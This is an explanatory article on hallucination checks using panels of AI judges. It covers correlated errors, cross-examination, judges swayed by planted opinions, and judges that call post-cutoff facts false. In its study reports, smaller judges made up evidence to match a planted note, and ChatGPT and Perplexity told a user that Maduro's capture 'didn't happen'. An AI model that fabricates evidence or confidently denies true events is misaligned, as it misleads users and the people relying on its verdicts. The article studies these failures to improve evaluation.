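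Better models may not solve the problem. On the multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would give 33%. More accurate models coincided more often, even when they came from different developers, and Goel and colleagues also report that errors become more alike as models improve. (The 60% is not an error correlation for the formula above, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place.)

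Choosing judges that differ from one another therefore helps more than adding similar ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used mostly the same kind of sentence data as Kohli and found that even 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. They then looked for better panels of five and seven by starting with the most accurate judges and replacing at most two with models ranked 15th to 32nd. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The accuracy gains are small, and finding them took labelled examples, but they show that the most accurate models do not always make the best panel.

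Current models still disagree often enough for a panel to be useful. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* tested five leading 2026 models with web search on 997 recent claims from users of a fact-checking platform. The models rated each claim on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". All five agreed on 37% of claims, and no rating had a majority on 11%. Many of the differences were slight, such as "True" against "Mostly True", but on 23% of claims at least two models were two or more steps apart.

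Lenz runs the platform and may have an interest in showing that chatbots disagree. The claims had no correct answers attached, and the models could not answer "unverifiable", so the figures measure disagreement, not accuracy. They still suggest that a panel checking real claims will often split, and that whoever runs the check needs a plan for those cases.

### Cross-examining a claim

One option is to question the chatbot that made the claim. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) bases this method on the cross-examination of witnesses in court. A chatbot that has invented a fact may contradict itself when it answers related questions, whereas one that has learned the fact should answer consistently. A second model, the examiner, generates the questions. The procedure has three stages, shown here with claim 10.

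1. **Opening questions.** The examiner receives the claim and writes questions that could expose an error. The software puts them to the chatbot one at a time. The examiner might ask which encyclicals Francis published and when each one appeared.
2. **Follow-ups.** The examiner reads the answers and decides whether to ask more, for up to five rounds. If the chatbot lists *Lumen fidei* in 2013 and *Laudato si'* in 2015, the examiner can ask which came first.
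3. **Verdict.** The examiner decides from the answers whether the original claim is correct. Here it should reject the claim, because the chatbot's own dates contradict it.

The examiners in the tests asked an average of six or seven questions per examination, of several kinds. In about 60% of the transcripts that Cohen and colleagues read, the examiner rephrased the claim as a question. It also asked about the claim's implications. For example, given the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, it asked whether he was known for directing any films. In about 30% of cases, it asked for evidence or documents.

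Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four general-knowledge datasets and had models turn their answers into claims. In one test, GPT-3 examined its own claims. Using the same model in both roles makes more sense here than in ordinary judging, because the examiner looks for contradictions in the answers and doesn't need separate knowledge.

| Method with GPT-3 | Precision | Detection rate |
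|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 75–80% | 18–23% |
| One cross-examination | 71–82% | 65–70% |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 79–83% | 71–78% |

The ranges cover the four sets of questions. The models rarely withdrew a claim when asked only whether they were sure, but more detailed questions exposed most of the errors. The precision figures and the number of true claims in each set imply a false alarm rate of roughly 5 to 20% for the majority of three. The results were similar when ChatGPT examined claims from the smaller LLaMA-7B.

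It is less clear how much follow-up questions help. Cohen and colleagues say that removing them cut the detection rate by 6 to 10 percentage points, but they compare the version without follow-ups to a majority vote over three examinations with them. A single examination by GPT-3 found 65 to 70% of false claims with follow-ups, and the version without them found 65 to 71%. If that version ran only once per claim, most of the 6 to 10 point difference came from repeating the examination.

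The examiner gave no clear verdict on 9 to 15% of claims, and Cohen and colleagues counted all of these as rejections. A hallucination check should mark such claims as unverifiable, since an inconclusive examination is not evidence of an error.

**Stable errors.** Cross-examination works best when a chatbot's invented details change under questioning. It can fail when the chatbot consistently gives the same false answer. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and said eight again when asked how many it has. An octahedron has six corners and eight faces. In about 80% of the sampled cases where an examiner accepted a false claim, the chatbot had supported it with at least one other false answer. Claim 14, that Vatican City became independent in 1939, could pass cross-examination in the same way if the chatbot keeps repeating the teacher's date.

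**Facts missing from the examiner's training data.** An examiner trained before Leo XIV's election has no information about his exhortation *Dilexi te*, the subject of claims 19 and 20. It should pass a consistent account if it follows its instructions and judges only the answers, but it may reject every answer that mentions Pope Leo if it relies on its training data instead. Cohen and colleagues did not test recent events, so their results don't show which outcome is more likely.

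The setup of the check can also make a true claim look invented. The chatbot learned about *Dilexi te* from a web search. If the examiner later questions it without the original conversation or search results, the chatbot may say that Francis is pope and appear to contradict itself. The software should restore the full conversation, including the search results, before the questioning. Even then, a chatbot may withdraw a true claim under pressure, so a changed answer is a reason to look for evidence but doesn't justify a verdict of "contradicted" on its own.

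Three examinations of one claim take about 20 questions, or about 400 for the teacher's 20 claims, so it makes sense to save the method for claims that split the panel or have no visible source. The published results come from 2023 models, and current chatbots may invent more consistent stories or make fewer errors of this kind.

### Showing judges each other's verdicts

Judges on a panel can work independently, or they can see each other's verdicts and discuss the claim, which is tempting when they disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes both approaches. In ChatEval, judges with different assigned personas debate over several turns before the software combines their verdicts. In the panel that Verga and colleagues proposed, the judges never see each other's work.

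Discussion can bring out evidence that one judge missed, but it can also spread one judge's mistake to the others. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an earlier opinion sways a judge. Their judges, which could open files, run code and query the result, checked whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database. Each judge ruled on a task three times without outside comment, then three more times after reading a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

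The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, as the task required, but failed the work because of the note. For the two Claude models, 67 to 75% of the harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge reached the right conclusion from the evidence and then abandoned it. Smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence that agreed with the note.

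Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success on four of the five sets of tasks. If the same holds for factual claims, a judge that sees another judge's "fabricated" verdict on a true claim is especially at risk of repeating the false alarm.

The note's wording and source also mattered. Confident statements changed more verdicts than hedged ones. In a related test, statements from a domain expert had the most effect and statements from an earlier model judge the least, though the effect was still substantial. Asking judges to check for a particular problem influenced them much less than telling them the problem existed.

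In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one sentence telling the judge not to rely on earlier reviews reduced harmful changes from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Only about a third of those corrections came from a better investigation, so the warning did some harm, but less than this drop suggests.

Brown and colleagues planted a single note that always contradicted the judge's first verdict, and their judges were checking completed tasks. A real panel discussing a factual claim would see a mixture of right and wrong opinions. The results still favour collecting all the verdicts separately before any discussion. If the judges disagree, the software can show each judge the passages the others cited and ask whether those passages settle the claim, without revealing who voted for what. The judges then share evidence with less pressure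 to agree. The person running the check should keep the first verdicts, because verdicts given after a discussion don't show whether the judges agreed independently or copied each other.

### Whether a second model can verify anything

Critics object that asking another model produces a second opinion, not verification. The second model can misread a source, accept an invented citation or make the same factual error as the first. Shared errors strengthen the objection, because agreement among several models may reflect similar training more than the truth. The objection applies fully to a panel working from memory.

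A judge that has to cite a passage can still be wrong, but its errors are easier to catch because a person can read the passage and see whether it supports the verdict. Testing a panel on claims with known answers also shows how often it is wrong. Once that error rate is known, the panel's verdicts can be useful even when they fall short of proof.

Ordinary software can do some of the checking without a model's opinion. It can test whether a link opens, whether a quotation appears in the cited document, and whether a date falls in the right month. If the chatbot cites a Vatican page for *Dilexi te*, software can confirm that the page exists and contains the title and date. The judge then only has to decide whether the page says this was Leo's first exhortation, and a person who doubts the verdict can check the same page.

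## Why a judge calls a new fact false

Claim 16 in the teacher's conversation is that Leo XIV was pope on 20 November 2025. It is true, but a judge with training data ending in January 2025 and no evidence to read will probably reject it. The error happens in four steps.

1. The judge has no record of Leo's election, which took place after its training data ends.
2. The judge has an older fact that conflicts with the claim. Its training data includes nearly twelve years of text naming Francis as pope.
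3. The judge treats the unfamiliar name as a sign of invention. Chatbots do invent people, papers and court cases, and a judge working from memory has no record of those either.
4. The judge has to choose between true and false. If it can't answer that it doesn't know, it picks "false".

A judge sometimes rejects a new fact only because it is unfamiliar, even though it conflicts with no older fact. This is usually why a judge rejects a new research paper.

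Telling the judge today's date may not prevent the error, since the Gemini model that denied Leo's existence had the year right. *CANDY* (2025), which tested models on Chinese misinformation, lists a similar failure, in which models relied on information that appeared often in their training data instead of the dates a user supplied. The models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average, although one, Yi-large, did so more than 95% of the time.

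A recent date alone does not seem to make a judge call a fact false. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges choosing between two answers consistently favoured the one labelled as written in 2025 over the one labelled 1950. Choosing the better answer is a different task from checking a fact, but the result suggests that judges object more to unfamiliar content than to recent dates.

### The denial of Maduro's capture

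On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's report.

Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes a Wired passage in which ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's "confusion" on causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture. It said Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

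The replies follow the four steps closely, except that nobody had forced the chatbots to choose between true and false. They had no record of the raid but did have an older fact, that Maduro was president, so they treated the news as invented.

Wired called the errors "expected behavior" because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its research partner, the Tow Center, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have used less computing power on it.

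CJR explains why ChatGPT lacked information about the raid, but not why it denied that the raid had happened. ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information about events that recent. A judge without a search tool always lacks information about such recent events, so the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the judge reports this lack of information or denies the event.

### Why the published cutoff misleads

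A judge's knowledge can become patchy well before its cutoff date, so it is not enough to distrust its verdicts only on later events. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model with a January 2025 cutoff will usually have seen much more text about 2022 than about December 2024.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) looked for the dates at which models' knowledge actually drops. A model drafted about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each tested model answered from memory and was told to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A grader model then scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average score dropped.

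| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Cutoff given by the model | Drops found by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's knowledge ended at about the date its developer, xAI, claimed. Claude Sonnet 4 had two partial cutoffs. Its score averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped ten months before the model's published cutoff. Asking the models for their cutoffs didn't help, because all four gave a date earlier than their developer's, in one case by almost three years.

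Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs reflect different stages of training. That may be right, but at least a dozen models from nine developers had their first drop in February 2023. The shared date could also mean that the questions became harder around then, or that the web text all these developers use changed. The later drops vary more between models, so they are better evidence about individual models.

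The knowledge cutoff a developer gives for a judge is therefore the latest date at which the judge's knowledge might end. False alarms can begin with facts from a year or more before that date.

### Real papers that judges flag as fake

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how often judges reject recent facts by having them decide whether a citation described a real publication. Conferences now screen submissions for invented citations, which the company GPTZero found in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

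In each test, the judge receives a bibliographic record with details such as the title, authors, conference and year, and labels it valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The main collection has 2,526 records. The real ones come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and nearly all describe papers from 2021 to 2023. The false ones contain 14 kinds of error, from an invented conference to a title one or two words off. The researchers made most of these by altering real records and collected 108 invented citations from published papers.

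Twelve language models judged the records from memory. To test them on newer papers, Kim and colleagues added a separate set of 448 records. Of these, 300 described real papers from 2024 and 2025, and 148 were false. The table shows the share of real papers that each judge flagged, excluding records it marked uncertain. The older papers come from a 1,119-record part of the main collection.

| Judge | Knowledge cutoff | False alarm rate, older papers | False alarm rate, 2024–2025 papers |
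|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | By October 2024 | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | By August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% |
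| Mistral Large | By mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | By June 2025 | 55.1% | 88.7% |

Eight of the twelve judges wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the real recent papers. Llama 4 Maverick would have seemed careful if tested only on the older papers, where its false alarm rate was 14.6%, but it flagged three-quarters of the newer ones.

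Most judges also caught more of the false records in the newer set, but only because they flagged nearly every record. GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 83.7% to 95.8%. With 300 real records and 148 false ones, its rates imply that about 38% of the records it flagged were false. If it had flagged every record, that figure would have been 33%.

The judges could answer "uncertain" for any record, so a forced choice does not explain these errors. GPT-5.1 used that answer for only 9 of the 448 records. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it included questions about whether the title matched known work by the authors and whether the year made sense, but didn't give the current date. A judge that treats 2024 as the current year could classify a 2025 paper as dated in the future.

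Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is about eleven months later. For papers from 2024, the false alarm rate fell from 56.2% with GPT-5.1 to 28.0% with GPT-5.4. For papers from 2025, it fell from 99.3% to 56.8%. GPT-5.4 gave no "uncertain" verdicts, so it improved by recognising more papers rather than by becoming more cautious. It still flagged more than a quarter of the 2024 papers, although all of them came out before its cutoff.

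The cutoff can't be the only cause, however. The two Gemini models have the same published cutoff, but Flash flagged more than twice as many recent papers as Pro. Qwen3-235B has a later cutoff than either and did worse than both.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 flagged about as many new papers as old ones. Kim and colleagues warn that their design can't establish why. The two models have the latest cutoffs in the group (Sonnet's is about level with GPT-5.4's), they come from the same developer, and they may have memorised the DBLP records from which the test papers came. Any of these three factors could produce the result.

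The researchers ran a follow-up test to try to rule out memorisation. They gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and conference. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and flagged 92% of them when judging. Opus 4.7 recalled 29%, but it accepted 84% of those it could not recall. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 87% of the papers it recalled and 50% of the others.

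Kim and colleagues take Opus's result as evidence that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its knowledge. Opus may instead accept whatever looks plausible. It marked only 1% of these papers uncertain, although it could not recall most of them, and it missed 28% of the false records among the 448. A judge that passes an unfamiliar paper has no more basis for its verdict than one that flags it, though passing does less harm when most citations are real.

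The exact percentages are also unstable. In a repeat of the test on older papers four months later, with the same model name and prompt, Opus's false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. In another test, rewording the prompt moved false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. A gap of a few points between two judges therefore means little, but neither effect is large enough to explain the gap between Opus at 7% and GPT-5.1 at 76%.

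### Reminding a judge of its cutoff

In a short addition to the prompt, Kim and colleagues also reminded the judge that its training data has a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence. They tested four models on the 448 newer records and on 150 older ones.

| Judge | False alarm rate on newer papers, without → with reminder | Newer records marked uncertain, with reminder | Older records marked uncertain, without → with reminder |
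|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% → 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% → 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% → 8.7% |

The two zeros cover only the records on which the judge still gave a verdict, so they don't show a complete fix. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on about 25 of the 448 records, and Qwen on one. Both models also stopped judging many older papers, including ones they had previously judged correctly.

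The reminder's wording probably explains part of this. Its instruction was to answer "uncertain" whenever the judge couldn't confidently recall a paper, whatever the paper's date, and it included neither today's date nor the model's cutoff. GPT-5.1 had recalled none of the 150 papers in the follow-up test, so marking nearly everything uncertain was close to following that instruction. A reminder with both dates might produce more selective answers, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

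Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the intended behaviour. It marked about half of the newer records uncertain and fewer than a tenth of the older ones, and its false alarm rate on the rest fell by nearly half. (The starting rate was 18.6%, from a later run than the one that gave 12.0% in the main results.) Someone using it would still have to check about half of the recent citations another way.

Gemini 2.5 Flash barely responded. This is odd, because in LLMLagBench it declined to answer 99% of questions about events after its last drop in knowledge. The tests differ in subject and wording, but the results suggest that a model can admit ignorance when asked a question and still call an unfamiliar fact false when asked to judge it. How a model answers questions about recent events therefore doesn't show how it will behave as a judge.

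### Older and conflicting results

*RealFactBench* found a similar decline with earlier models and ordinary factual claims. Seven models labelled claims true, false or unknown, and all of them did worse on recent claims. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and is averaged here over true and false claims.) GPT-4o answered "unknown" on 29.0% of the recent claims, up from 7.5% of the older ones, but its other verdicts on them were no better than guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell least, from 72.91% to 64.36%. These models are now out of date, and the scores don't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

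*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), however, found no decline in accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 72.6% of claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% of later ones, and GPT-3.5 improved even more. One explanation it offers is that developers kept adjusting these models with human feedback after the cutoff.

The mix of claims could also produce such a result. Suppose 90 of 100 recent claims are false, as can happen in collections from fact-checking websites. A judge that rejects all of them is right 90% of the time, although its false alarm rate is 100%. Many false claims about new events are also easy to reject without knowing about the event. For example, a judge can doubt that the World Economic Forum implants microchips without having read about a particular meeting of the organisation. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, general knowledge was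 the evaluator model's stated basis for 122 of the 240 false claims in the final set.

A model can also use old knowledge to answer questions about new subjects correctly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests models on amended laws, criticises an earlier set of legal questions for not ensuring that its recent questions depended on what had changed in the law. A model could therefore answer them from the old version.

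*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) also found that performance was largely stable from year to year. But without help, its models performed too poorly to decline much. DeepSeek-V3, working from memory, correctly rated 26% of 6,137 political claims.

These results measure overall accuracy, while HALLMARK measures how often judges reject true statements, so the two don't contradict each other. A hallucination check needs HALLMARK's measure, particularly for a chatbot that searches the web and is usually right about recent events.

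### Why a panel may not help

In the earlier voting example, each judge was wrong on 20% of claims, and a majority vote of three independent judges cut the error rate to 10.4%. On new facts, the same arithmetic makes the result worse. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 70% of true claims about recent events. The majority's error rate is then:

3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 + 0.343 = 78.4%

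The error rate rises to 83.7% with five judges and 90.1% with nine. Voting favors the answer each judge is more likely to give, so it helps only when each judge is right more often than wrong.

If the three judges' errors were independent, they would disagree on 63% of these claims, and whoever runs the check could examine those further. But judges with similar cutoffs lack the same facts, so their errors tend to coincide. If the errors coincide completely, the panel is wrong on 70% of the claims, compared with 78.4% if they are independent, but every wrong verdict is unanimous. A check that re-examines only disputed claims would miss all of these errors.

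Adding one well-informed judge to a panel isn't enough to prevent false alarms. For recent papers, HALLMARK found false alarm rates of 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75.9% for GPT-5.1 and 79.3% for Mistral Large. If these three judges, each from a different developer, make independent errors, a majority vote flags 64% of real papers, over five times as many as Sonnet alone. Even if their errors are not independent, the majority flags at least 55%, because the rates for GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large add up to 155%, so both must flag at least 55% of the same papers.

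Requiring all three judges to agree would reduce the false alarm rate to about 7% if their errors are independent. The panel would then catch about 75% of the false records, compared with 82% for Sonnet alone. In effect, Sonnet's verdicts determine most of the panel's decisions, and the other two judges add little.

Choosing judges from different developers therefore doesn't prevent a panel from calling true recent claims false unless most of the judges have the relevant information. Someone assembling a panel can compare the judges' training cutoffs with the dates of the claims, but no judge working from memory will have a cutoff late enough to cover last week's news.

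### The better-informed chatbot looks worse

Outdated knowledge also leads judges to pass false claims. After Leo's election in May 2025, several chatbots still said that Francis was the current pope, and a judge trained before then will readily accept that claim. Pęzik and colleagues warn that this could happen in their own test, even though the grader had reference answers. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he was still alive as of 2025. He died on 21 March 2025, but the grader could give the reply a high score because it sounds reasonable.

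Together, the two errors can reverse a comparison between chatbots. The teacher's chatbot made 20 claims, of which 12 were older and true, 2 were older and false, and 6 were newer and true. Suppose a second chatbot, without web search, makes the same 14 older claims, plus six that were true in January 2025 but no longer are, such as that Francis is the current pope. The judge, which has a January 2025 cutoff, is right about all the older claims but wrongly flags 70% of the newer true ones and accepts all the outdated ones. It therefore flags about six claims from the teacher's chatbot and two from the second, although the teacher's chatbot made two false claims and the second made eight.

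| Chatbot | Claims that are false | Claims the judge flags | Actual rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With web search | 2 | 2 + 4.2 = 6.2 | 10% | 31% |
| Without web search | 8 | 2 | 40% | 10% |

The chatbot with search makes a quarter as many false claims, but the judge scores it as hallucinating three times as often. A developer who chose between the two by this score would pick the one that gives users outdated information. Using the score in training would be worse, because it would reward the chatbot for avoiding recent facts or repeating old ones.

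A similar distortion can appear when a team tracks one chatbot over time with the same judge. At first, the chatbot may make no claims about events after the judge's cutoff. If 30% of its claims are about such events a year later, and the judge wrongly flags 70% of those claims, the measured hallucination rate rises by 21 percentage points without any change in the chatbot's accuracy. If the team then switches to a newer judge, the rate falls and the chatbot seems to have improved.

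## Giving the judge evidence along with the claim

The teacher's chatbot got the news of Leo XIV's election from a web search, so the conversation already contained the evidence that a judge working from memory lacks. A judge that is given those search results can check whether they support the claim instead of having to recall who the pope is.

Giving the judge evidence works if the evidence covers the claim and the judge follows it. Judges sometimes fail to follow it, either because they reject a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training or because they rely on an incomplete record over documents that contain what the record left out.

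### What to supply

| Evidence | What it can decide in the teacher's conversation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation's own documents and tool results | Whether claims 15 to 20 match the pages the chatbot found | Whether those pages are right, and any claim the chatbot made from memory |
| A reference answer | Any claim it covers, such as which encyclical came first | Everything nobody wrote an answer for |
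| A dated briefing | Claims 15 to 17, and outdated claims such as "Francis is the pope" | Events missing from the briefing |
| Today's date | No claim by itself | Whether anything happened |

The judge should get the tool results exactly as the chatbot got them, with the address and date of each page. A summary written by the chatbot could repeat the error the judge is looking for. With the original pages, the judge can check whether the chatbot reported its sources correctly, but not whether those sources are accurate.

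A reference answer is the most direct way to check a claim, and the HalluLens judge that had one was right more than 95% of the time. Real conversations rarely come with reference answers, though. Another model could write them, but it may have the same outdated information as the judge.

A dated briefing is a short list of events since the judge's knowledge cutoff, such as Pope Francis's death on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV's election on 8 May. One briefing can serve every conversation from the same week. It should state which period it covers and that it is incomplete, because a judge may otherwise treat an omission as proof that an event didn't happen.

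Including today's date adds only a few words to the prompt and makes clear which month "last month" refers to, but it doesn't provide any information about events after the judge's training cutoff.

### An instruction for the judge

An instruction that requires grounding might run as follows, with the claim and the evidence placed after it.

1. Today is 20 November 2025. Your training data ends before this date, and the world may have changed since then.
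2. Decide the claim only from the evidence below. Do not use your memory to overrule the evidence or to reject the claim.
3. Copy the passage that decides the claim, word for word, and name the document it comes from.
4. If no passage decides the claim, answer "unverifiable". A document that doesn't mention something does not contradict it.
5. If two pieces of evidence disagree, or the evidence conflicts with what you remember, describe the conflict in a separate field.

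Suppose the evidence includes a news page from October 2025 that calls *Dilexi te* Leo's first apostolic exhortation. The judge can quote that sentence and mark claims 19 and 20 as supported. The page doesn't mention *Laudato si'*, so claim 10 is unverifiable unless another document gives the order of Francis's encyclicals.

Software can check that the passage quoted in step 3 appears in the document and discard the verdict if it doesn't. In step 5, the judge can record a disagreement without changing its verdict. The experiments below tested several of these features separately, so anyone using the whole instruction should test it on their own judges first.

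### What a judge can do with nothing to read

A judge without evidence can flag many claims without identifying what is wrong with them. Shah and colleagues first tried their test of outdated internet standards on a small set of documents. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 outdated ones, but it gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the standard, for only 11. With the text of both documents, it gave the right reason for 22. Counting flags alone would have missed this improvement, because the judge had already flagged all 24 without the text.

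It helps to find out in advance which claims a judge has no information about, for example by asking it in a separate request what it would base each verdict on. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* used this method, and GPT-4o-mini reported no factual basis for 108 of the 240 false claims in the main experiment.

It then rated the believability of the false claims, and of 40 true ones about the same events, from 1 to 7, answering as each of 50 simulated American adults. On average, true claims scored 1.27 points higher than the false claims for which it had reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than those for which it had reported no basis. These reports therefore predicted where its ratings would be least useful for telling true claims from false ones.

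Answers to the same question could show which claims in a conversation most need evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reported no factual basis for 105 of the 240 false claims. In HALLMARK, reminding the same model of its cutoff barely increased how often it answered "uncertain" about recent papers. The subjects and prompts differ, but a model may be more likely to report that it lacks a factual basis when asked about that separately than when asked for a verdict.

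The same experiment also tested a briefing about persuasion tactics instead of news. It described 13 groups of tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear or authority, and reminded the model that true claims can use them too. With this briefing, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's average ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 points to 2.06, as ratings of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and ratings of false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63. Simply asking whether the claim was accurate left the gap at 0.77.

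The reminder mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers taught it the tactics without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its average rating of false claims did not fall. That kind of change would produce false alarms in a hallucination check.

This briefing would probably do little to help a hallucination check. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims for the experiment, and for 192 of the 240 its prompt supplied the same kind of persuasion tactics that the briefing later taught. A chatbot's error, such as a wrong year for Vatican City's independence, isn't written to persuade, so it has no such tactics to detect. The briefing also added no facts about the events, and a judge needs such facts to decide whether Leo XIV is pope.

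### When the reference contradicts the judge's memory

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference answer by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They told each judge to grade an answer against the reference, so a judge that followed its instructions should have accepted an answer that matched a false reference. For example, they replaced Shere Khan, the correct answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with Bing Russell.

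| Reference shown to the judge | Answer to grade | Right verdict under the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

Lee and colleagues took questions from four existing datasets: 1,000 each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about people, works and places) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They swapped references in two main ways. A random swap used the answer to another question of the same type, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. A plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept only plausible swaps that all 13 judges considered wrong, so every one conflicted with the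 judges' own knowledge.

The main measure is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reference:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, giving equal weight to answers that match the reference and answers that conflict with it. A judge that rejects every answer therefore scores 50%. A judge that relies only on the reference has a gap of about zero.

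The table gives the results for random swaps on SciQ, where most judges did worst. The last two columns split the swapped-reference accuracy into its two halves.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | Conflicting answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 75% |
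| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 26% | 88% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 23% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 40% | 48% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 42% |
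| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 23% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. If a true but surprising reference had the same effect, GPT-4o would flag most of the correct answers, even though it had the evidence for them.

The small Qwen reasoning model accepted 93% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, but also most of those that contradicted it, presumably because those answers matched its own knowledge. A judge like this would raise few false alarms but miss many outdated claims. For example, given a briefing that names Leo as pope, it might accept both "Leo is the pope" and "Francis is the pope".

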